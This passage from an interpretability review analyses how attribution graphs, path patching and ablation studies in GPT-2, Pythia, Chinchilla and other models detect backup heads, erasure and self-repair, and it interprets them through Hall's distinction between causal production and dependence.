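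Tracing contributions makes redundant causes easier to see. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 2, and two earlier features each send it 3. Removing either one alone would leave it active, so a test that removes one at a time and checks whether the feature stays on would miss both. A graph of the contributions shows both as edges of strength 3.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the graph for this prompt has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other leads from features for Michael Jordan to features related to basketball. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a smaller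 one on the other group, as expected if the paths ran in parallel.

In broader tests, one feature's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first feature had on the second. The same change made in the substitute model and in the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for individual steps than for long chains.

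These checks use interventions, so they test dependence. But Ameisen and colleagues distinguish between whether a graph describes mechanisms the model really uses and whether the output needs those mechanisms. They note that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if it isn't strictly necessary, especially when several work in parallel. This is close to Hall's reason for separating production from dependence, although they don't use his terms.

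By default, the graphs leave out double prevention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features, which lets the model answer. The familiar-entity features act like Billy when he shoots down the enemy pilot. The graph includes only active features, so it omits the suppressed "can't answer" features and this part of the explanation. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked for features active for either name.

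The substitute can also shorten the causal chain. A single cross-layer feature may stand for a series of similar features that activate one another in successive layers. On a prompt about capitals, features for Copenhagen activate features for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The graph based on cross-layer features doesn't show this exchange. The graph is easier to read, but it may omit intermediate events that an account of production should include.

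### Explaining where a head attends

Freezing attention leaves a larger gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces the prediction directly to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes their graphs essentially useless. Freezing attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, also treats attention weights as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

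Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting up the attention score, which is the match between a query and a key before softmax. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features $f_i$ with activities $a_i$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $g_j$ with activities $b_j$, then, apart from constant and error terms,

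$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the matrices that compute queries and keys. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The heads that carried "Sally" forward were looking partly for names in general and partly for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys, the model no longer predicted "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

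Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts attending to it, so attention itself seems to have backups. Their method explains attention scores, not the attention weights that result from competition between those scores, and it does not automatically identify which competing words mattered.

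Other methods also make attention easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) explains why a head attends to a token without first training a network to find features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer positions. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attributed effect after this training, compared with more than forty before. The number of heads involved therefore depends on training as well as on the task, and the five-head result applies to the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

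### How path patching found the name movers

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers with path patching, which intervenes on the network more directly. The researcher chooses a sender, which here is an attention head, and a receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final state of the stream. The method also needs a second sentence, here a matching one from the three-name set that Wang and colleagues also used for mean ablation. The procedure has four steps:

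1. Run the model on both sentences and record all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the new sentence. Freeze every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs and normalisation.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver react, and measure the change in the logit difference.

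To find heads that affect the output directly, Wang and colleagues used the final state of the stream at the end of the sentence as the receiver. They tried every head as the sender and averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

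The name movers could stand out in patching, even though removing all three barely changes the score, because patching freezes the backup heads in layers 10 and 11. When a researcher patches head 9.9, those heads keep their outputs from the original run, so they can't respond to the change as they could in the removal experiment. The preemption network gives the same pair of results.

Which effects count as direct depends on how one divides the network into components. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs, so their "direct" effect includes whatever later MLPs do with a head's output. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) treats MLPs as separate components, so its direct path from one MLP to the logits bypasses all later MLPs. Suppose a head writes 1 towards the right name, and a later MLP responds by adding 2. The head's direct effect is 3 under the first definition and 1 under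 the second. If the MLP instead writes −1, the effects are 0 and 1. Neither definition is mistaken, but they can rank heads differently.

The choice of the second prompt also matters. In the "greater-than" task, a model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The original study compared this with a sentence in which the first year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important on both sentences, presumably because choosing a number above 01 still requires a comparison. When they used a year ending in 00 instead, the heads that perform the comparison became less important on the second sentence, which made the contrast clearer. They argue that this sensitivity to the choice of prompt makes patching fragile. One could also say that researchers ask a different contrastive question with each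 second prompt, but they then need to specify which one.

### Is path patching a test of production?

Path patching compares what happened with what would have happened if the sender had transmitted something else. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes this as intervening on an edge of the causal graph instead of a node. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) makes this precise by giving each receiver its own copy of the components that feed it, so that one can change the input to one path without changing the others, and shows that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. Path patching therefore tests dependence with other paths held fixed.

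One could object that patching is not evidence of production because it is also a counterfactual test. If one such test fails for Suzy's throw, using another seems to repeat the mistake. The objection is stronger because the patched run combines one sentence's frozen heads with another sentence's sender, a combination that may never occur naturally.

The best reply is that on a direct route the comparison recovers something that was present in the actual run. If one ignores the MLPs and holds the normalisation fixed, patching head $h$ changes the logit difference by

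$$\Delta = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot h(x_{\text{new}})}{\sigma} - \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot h(x_{\text{orig}})}{\sigma}.$$

The first term should be close to zero on average, because the new names are random and don't favor "Mary" over "John". The second is the head's direct logit attribution on the original sentence, so the fall in the score is roughly the head's actual contribution. Freezing the backups keeps them as they were, so the comparison measures the process that took place and excludes the one that would have replaced it.

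On these routes, path patching is good evidence of production. Other evidence supports this for the name movers, which attend mainly to "Mary", copy names in general and write towards the name they attend to. The negative name movers write against "Mary", but the final margin still strongly favours "Mary". The name movers helped to produce "Mary" in the sense that they wrote a vector that favours the answer and reaches the output. This is an inference from Hall's criteria, and it doesn't require the answer to depend on the name movers.

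Path patching and production come apart in at least three kinds of case:

- Two causes may each be sufficient, as in the symmetric network. Path patching then misses both.
- A later head may have erased the sender's output. Because the eraser is frozen, path patching still reports an effect.
- The route may carry a signal that controls what another head copies. Changing the signal can reverse the answer even if the sender never carried the name.

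Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is also a test of dependence, although its name suggests following an answer through the network. Mueller classes it as patching with Gaussian noise. Researchers corrupt part of the prompt with noise, restore one internal state to its normal value and measure how much of the right answer returns. In the preemption network, if both parts were off in the corrupted run, restoring A's 1 brings the answer back, while restoring B's 0 does nothing. Restoration can therefore pick out the cause that was active, but it measures whether the output depends on that state in a corrupted run.

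### Heads that steer attention without carrying the name

The S-inhibition heads are the hardest components to classify. After Wang and colleagues found the name movers, they investigated what the name movers depend on. The name movers' value matrices seemed to just copy names, and their keys at "Mary" probably held little information about the task because she appears so early in the sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching to test which heads affect the name movers through their queries. Patching any of the four S-inhibition heads along this route caused a significant drop, and patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

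These heads attend mostly to the second "John" and transmit two signals about that name. The token signal identifies the name to avoid, and the position signal identifies where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by replacing the four heads' outputs with those from altered sentences and recomputing the later components. Inverting a signal made it point to "Mary" instead of "John". The table gives the resulting logit differences.

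| Position signal | Original token signal | Random token signal | Inverted token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Inverted | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

The results fit the weighted sum $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each signal counts as 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0. The average error is 7% of the normal score. With both signals inverted, the model favors "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary", because the name movers now copy "John". The answer therefore depends on the S-inhibition heads, although under normal conditions neither of their signals carries the name "Mary".

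The S-inhibition heads' contribution is arguably indirect production, because an unbroken chain of active components leads from them to the output. The heads write a vector that the name movers read when forming their queries. Those queries determine where the name movers attend, and what the name movers copy reaches the final stream. Nothing in that chain is obviously an absence. The S-inhibition heads help produce the queries, so if production is transitive, they also seem to help produce whatever the queries produce.

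The case for double prevention is that "John" competes with "Mary" for the name movers' attention. Without the S-inhibition heads, the name movers would attend more to "John" and so copy "Mary" less strongly. The S-inhibition heads would then contribute to the output "Mary" only by preventing something that would have prevented it, as Billy's shot does.

The better description depends on how the heads change the attention scores. Suppose that without the heads, "Mary" and "John" both score 2 and one other word scores 0. The heads could either lower John's score to −2 or raise Mary's to 4.

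| | "Mary" | "John" | Other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without S-inhibition | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| Lower John's score to −2 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Raise Mary's score to 4 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

"Mary" gains exactly the same amount of attention either way. If the heads only lower the score of "John", the ratio of the weight on "Mary" to the weight on the other word stays at about 7 to 1. The heads have only weakened a competitor, which is double prevention. If they raise the score of "Mary", the ratio rises to about 55 to 1. They have then strengthened the match through which the name movers copy the name, which is closer to indirect production.

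The shift in attention that Wang and colleagues observed is compatible with both, but the signals make the first more likely. They contain John's name and position, which the name movers need in order to attend less to "John". So the S-inhibition heads are probably double preventers with respect to "Mary". This is also an inference from Hall's criteria, and comparing attention to "Mary" with attention to words other than the two names would test it.

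The verdict also depends on the level of detail. Treated as a single unit, each name mover receives the name from one place and a query signal from another, and both seem to help produce its output. Inside the head, the query signal appears mainly to reduce attention to "John". Hall accepts different verdicts at different levels in this kind of case. A circuit diagram with one node per head has an arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers either way, so it doesn't show whether those heads supply a name or suppress a competing one.

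## Where removal and direct contribution disagree

The name movers contribute strongly and directly to the score for "Mary", yet removing all three hardly lowers it. Researchers who took both measurements on other models and tasks found the same kind of gap. The gap can appear because a backup takes over, which is a case of preemption. It can also appear without preemption, when a later component stops cancelling what the removed one wrote or when the final normalisation magnifies whatever remains.

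### Whole layers in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects for every attention and MLP layer of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model built to the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt is about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the model's most likely next token. They measured the direct effect by direct logit attribution. For the total effect, they resample-ablated the layer at the final position with its outputs on 15 other prompts and averaged the results.

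For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested. It should do at least as much, because later layers also lose the input they received from it. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers, which have few layers after them. Removing the earliest layers had a large effect, but their direct effect was almost zero because they affect the output mainly through later layers.

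To find out what offset the damage, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and remeasured every later layer's direct contribution. In their examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Dropout can't explain it, because DeepMind trained this model without it. Several later MLP layers' direct contributions to the top token, which had been negative, also became less negative.

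The total compensation is the sum of these changes,

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left(d_l^{\,\text{ablated}} - d_l^{\,\text{intact}}\right),$$

where $d_l$ is the direct contribution of layer $l$. Over the full set of prompts, compensation offset about 70% of the loss at the middle layers. It was incomplete on average at every layer past the thirteenth. It was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response.

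The source of the compensation changed with depth. After early ablations, later attention layers supplied more of it, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, even though hardly any other component took over that layer's work. The Hydra comparison therefore fits the compensation from attention layers but not that from MLPs.

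### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta d_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta d_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token and its replacement contributes nothing, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, self-repair is negative, which means that later components needed the head's output and now perform worse.

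Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation to run this test on every head of Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of its training text. Many heads were self-repaired on average, but only partly, so removing them still noticeably lowered the correct logit.

The effects also varied widely around their averages. In Pythia-410M, a smaller model, later components could restore anywhere from almost none of a head's contribution to more than all of it, depending on the token. When they restored more than all of it, removing the head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 often contributed a lot, but the size of its contribution was a poor predictor of how much damage its removal would do.

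It was especially puzzling that heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were also self-repaired, because no other component comes after them. In Pythia models, each layer's MLP runs in parallel with its heads, so even the last MLP doesn't receive their output. The only step left is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length.

### Repair by rescaling

Let $S$ be that number in the intact run and $S'$ the number after ablation. For a head that affects nothing but the final stream, Rushing and Nanda show that

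$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d_{\text{head}}.$$

Subtracting $\Delta d_{\text{head}}$ from both sides gives the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta d_{\text{head}}\right).$$

The second bracket is what the rest of the network contributes. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and the normalisation magnifies what remains. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, rescaling the remaining 9.5 adds back $0.02 \times 9.5 = 0.19$, more than a third of the 0.5 removed.

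Rescaling can also add to the damage if what remains favours the wrong token, as in the two-number example from the previous section.

How often ablation shortens the stream depends on the replacement value. On the 2% of tokens where head 11.2 in Pythia-160M contributed most, the stream got shorter about 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been contributing positively to it.

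Across many layers and models, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda offer this only as a rough indication. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100%, because a few extreme values otherwise dominated the average. The figure is a share of the head's direct contribution, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of all the self-repair.

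### Three mechanisms with the same measurements

In Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$, so the net effect is $0.3x$. Removing the early component lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, so self-repair is $0.7x$, although nothing has replaced the missing contribution.

The table compares this with a backup and with rescaling. In each case, component A contributes 1 and the rest of the network contributes 7. A later component, B, is present only in the first two rows.

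| What compensates | Logit in the intact run | Logit after removing A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B becomes active | 7 + 1 + 0 = 8 | 7 + 0 + 0.7 = 7.7 | −0.3 |
| B stops erasing | 7 + 1 − 0.7 = 7.3 | 7 + 0 + 0 = 7 | −0.3 |
| Normalisation magnifies the rest by 10% | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 × 1.1 = 7.7 | −0.3 |

A direct contribution of 1 and a loss of 0.3 are therefore compatible with three causal structures. Applying Hall's terms to these structures is an inference, since Rushing and Nanda don't discuss production.

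When B is a backup, all of A's contribution reaches the output in the intact run, and B contributes nothing. Removing A understates what A produced, because B then makes up 70% of the loss. This is preemption, though incomplete, since B does not make up the other 30%.

When B is an eraser, only 0.3 of A's contribution survives. Removal correctly measures what A adds on balance, while the direct contribution overstates it. The two measurements differ here even though dependence and production agree.

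In rescaling, the other contributions count for more once A is gone, but no component involved could have done A's work. One can also say that A added 1 but, by lengthening the stream, shrank the other contributions from 7.7 to 7, so its net contribution was 0.3. On that description, rescaling resembles erasure, except that A suppresses the other contributions.

### Telling a backup from an eraser

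Backups and erasers are both later components whose direct contribution rises when A is removed. A backup's contribution is near zero in the intact run and becomes positive after the ablation, while an eraser's starts negative and moves up towards zero. A component that goes from −2 to 1 does both, and two thirds of its change comes from no longer opposing the answer. If a component's contribution starts well above zero and rises further, it was already helping to produce the answer, so it isn't merely a backup.

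McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, plotted $x$ against $y$ for the heads that come after the name movers in GPT-2 small. They measured each component's share of the repair as

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the apparent backup behaviour on this task. Both started with large negative contributions, so much of that behaviour was a reduction in their opposition to the right name. Some of the 39% may be active support instead, because Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 ended up writing in favour of the right name. Other heads started with contributions near zero and became positive, as backups should.

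The negative heads do the same thing on ordinary text. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it would suppress a second "love", making "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and found that it explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

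They also checked that the name movers cause the suppression. They replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from sentences containing three different names. The negative heads then paid almost equal attention to the two names instead of favouring "Mary". This check is needed because a component can write against the right answer for reasons unrelated to A, and would then keep doing so after A is removed.

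The backup heads respond in the opposite way. An analysis of the weights indicates that when a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend to that name less. Removing the name mover lets them attend to the name and copy it. This is closer to Hall's early preemption, where the main cause blocks the backup, than to the case of Billy, whose rock is already in the air. It is less clear which part of the name movers' signal restrains the backup heads. Removing the output direction for "Mary" from that signal hardly affected most of them, so they must respond mainly to something else in it.

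Rushing and Nanda have some evidence that backup name movers don't respond only because ablation has put the network in an unnatural state. These heads also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, and they began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds a partial answer, and that each layer makes whatever changes still seem needed. The first head able to copy the name does so, and later heads don't because it has already been copied. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis and regard it as speculative. It fits some heads better than others. For instance, the heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups.

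The comparison of $x$ and $y$ can also give different answers at different levels of detail. When Rushing and Nanda removed head 10.11 from Pythia-160M, they examined tokens for which the last MLP layer compensated strongly. That layer usually supported the correct token even in the intact run, so the layer as a whole appears to compensate by adding support. But its most strongly compensating neuron usually wrote against the token and did so less after the ablation, so much of the repair at the neuron level came from reduced erasure.

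A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the last layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons responsible can vary from token to token. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so a few erasers don't account for the whole response.

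### How the mixture changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the three mechanisms with an exact account of where the lost contribution goes:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the fall in the logit difference and $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the removed heads. $R$ is the opposition released by copy-suppression heads, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

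One experiment on the indirect object task used GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, excluding any that suppress copying. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation. The suppressing heads had contributed 0.41 logits against the right name before the ablation, so the ablation removed most of their suppression.

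Besides preemption, $B$ includes the effects of name-copying heads that were already active and write more after the ablation, and of any MLP layers that erase less. To find the share due to true backups, one would have to compare each component's contribution before and after the ablation.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, after ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly higher than before. The largest model's margin fell by 0.38 logits, so it restored only about a quarter of what was removed. The OPT family of models showed the same trend.

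Removal was therefore most misleading about direct contribution in the smallest model, mostly because of released suppression rather than backups. Released suppression alone offset about 73% of the loss there, compared with little more than 10% in the largest model. The smallest model's suppressing heads normally wrote 1.1 logits against the right name, while the largest model's wrote only 0.2, so the largest model had less suppression to release. Its other components also compensated less on balance, although a small net change can hide large increases in some heads that are cancelled by decreases in others.

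### Is all self-repair released opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They say later components already counteract a signal in the intact model, and ablating that signal releases this opposition without activating anything.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activation of these neurons along a scale, $\lambda$, on which 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured how much various later neurons and other small parts supported the verdict. Within this range, the support followed a nearly straight line:

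$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts, of which 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the part supported the verdict more as the main neurons supported it less. They call such parts counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the support at values in between, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect object task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

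This is good evidence against backups that stay off until the damage passes a threshold. But a backup can also respond in a straight line. Suppose A is 1 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0 at $\lambda = -1$. The backup and the eraser from the table then contribute

$$0.7(1 - A) = 0.35 - 0.35\lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.7A = -0.35 - 0.35\lambda.$$

The backup and the eraser are both counterweights with the same slope, but in the intact run the backup contributes 0 and the eraser −0.7. A negative slope therefore can't show that a component opposed the answer before the ablation; for that, one also needs its starting value. The four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues present in most detail did start out opposing the verdict. Gemma's, for example, went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers pushed the main neurons well beyond their natural range. But they describe other parts as inert in the intact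 model, as one would expect of a backup.

Their scale also shows how far an ordinary ablation can go. If $v$ is the replacement value, $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two matching statements, and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the normal one, the ablation corresponds to

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

For a neuron with an activation of 4 on this statement and 2 on the opposite one, $m$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -3$, well past the value for the opposite statement. The ablation therefore removes the information and also pushes hard towards the wrong verdict, and a counterweight will respond to that push. The same component can thus show different amounts of self-repair on different prompts, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

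Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because replacing an activation with its value on an opposite statement need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the four larger models on only one task, at one token position.

### Erasure in the intact network

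If erasers exist, they should be visible without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for them by comparing what successive layers write to the residual stream. They measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of each pair of layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The main test used about 100,000 tokens of text.

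In five of seven families of models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, neighbouring layers tended to write vectors that opposed each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. If two such vectors are equal in length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, and MLPs did most of the cancelling.

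To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down before it reached the later layer. The opposition strengthened when they doubled the contribution and weakened when they reduced it, changing roughly linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the later layer often produced output in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. The same layer can therefore counteract the earlier layer in the intact model and act as something like a backup for it after an ablation. Patrawala and colleagues caution that a change as extreme as full removal may trigger an unrelated form of self-repair.

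The cancelling is also more selective than the average shows. For each main direction in the earlier layer's output, the later layer tended either to cancel it almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer produces several possible features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, though they haven't tested this directly.

These results suggest that erasure is a normal part of how many models work, and they weaken the case for treating everything a layer writes as something it produced in the output. They don't show how much of any particular answer is erased, because the similarity compares whole vectors, and most of what a layer writes may have nothing to do with the next token. GPT-2 is one of the two model families without the pattern, so the results give no new reason to doubt that the name movers' contribution reaches the output.

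### When gradients and removal disagree

Removal can also conflict with another measure of importance, the gradient, which is how strongly the model's error would respond to a small change in a component's weights. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradients with ablation in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had four layers, each with four heads and an MLP. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones.

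For reversal, the two measures ranked the components similarly, with a correlation of 0.72. For sorting, the correlation averaged only 0.27 over ten training runs, and in one run it was −0.18. Some components, which Ye calls Gradient Bloats, had large gradients but seemed to matter little when removed. Removing one from a sorting model lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. In two of the ten models, accuracy fell to zero.

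Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but the prediction used is the average loss from removing a single head. Removing several heads would cause a larger loss than that even without redundancy. Ye's counts imply about 3.5 such heads per model, so adding their individual losses would give roughly 11 points. The actual loss is about four times that, which is strong evidence of redundancy in these models.

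Ye concludes that the Bloats compensate for one another, but didn't measure whether any component changed its output after an ablation. Of the 35 heads classed as Bloats across the ten sorting models, 21 were in the second layer. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other's removal, so many of these were probably active together from the start, which is closer to symmetric overdetermination than to preemption. A large gradient also can't establish what a component wrote towards the answer, because it shows only that changing the component would affect the error.

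## What removing and freezing components in combination shows

Ye's joint removals revealed redundancy that single removals had hidden, but they couldn't show whether the surviving heads had been active all along or had changed their output to make up for the loss. To find out, researchers have to combine interventions, such as removing one component and then removing or freezing another.

### Why a backup can look irrelevant

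In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues prove that tests of one component at a time can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. Their proof relies on an example much like this one. Three parts, A, B and N, each output 1, and the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is

$$Y = 2\,[A + (1 - A)B].$$

While A is 1, the factor $1 - A$ is 0, so B has no influence. N doesn't appear in the formula at all.

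| Parts removed | Y |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A, B or N alone | 2 |
| A and N | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |

In the intact network, B and N have the same activation, and removing either leaves Y at 2. Changing either one slightly also leaves Y unchanged, so the gradient of Y is zero for both. Any score based only on these three measurements must therefore be the same for B and N.

Gong and colleagues treat A as the main cause and B as its dormant backup. But the formula is equivalent to $2(A + B - AB)$, in which A and B are interchangeable. The example therefore fits symmetric overdetermination at least as well as preemption. It also shows that single tests can miss either kind of redundancy.

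The proof shows only that such networks can exist. In the earlier preemption network, where $B = 1 - A$ and $Y = A + B$, removing B also leaves Y unchanged, but a small increase in B raises Y. A gradient would therefore distinguish that backup from an irrelevant part.

### Measuring how much a component's effect grows

The remedy is to measure each candidate's effect twice, before and after removing a chosen "primary set" $S$. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after removing the components in $M$. The two effects of removing a candidate $u$ are

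$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of the logit changes $v_i$, weighted by those probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is thus the variance of the logit changes, which the researchers average over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't affect $\mathcal{E}$, because it doesn't affect the softmax output.

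In the three-part example, suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only tokens. A logit difference of 2 gives "Mary" a probability of 88%. Removing B while A is present changes no logits, so the effect has size 0. After A is removed, removing B lowers the logit for "Mary" by 2, an effect of size $0.88 \times 0.12 \times 2^2 \approx 0.42$. B's growth is therefore 0.42, and N's is 0.

A would also score 0.42 if B were the primary set. The score shows that one part can replace another, but not which one produced the answer in the original run.

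When the primary set has several members, a candidate's effect may depend on each member, on pairs of members, or on all of them together. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect, $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$, is exactly the sum of all seven, so nobody has to measure each one separately.

### What the backup name movers contribute

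Gong and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 small, using zero ablation and sentences from a single template. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contributions of the heads changed much more.

| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
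| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The paper attributes the small drop in the margin to the backups, but they supplied only about half of the repair. Their contribution rose by 1.11, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more. Those other heads include the negative name movers, so some of the increase probably came from the negative name movers lowering the margin less.

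The backups also contributed 0.57 before the removal, a third of what they contributed afterwards, whereas Billy contributes nothing to the shattering when Suzy's rock gets there first. If writing towards the answer counts as production, the backups as a group already helped to produce "Mary", so preemption here is a matter of degree. This is an inference from Hall's criteria. Individual backups can come closer to Billy's role. Head 10.6, for example, contributed only 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the removal.

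The backups' response is gradual as well. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average loss from removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise is nearly linear, like the responses that Ahmad and colleagues found, with no threshold at which the backups switch on.

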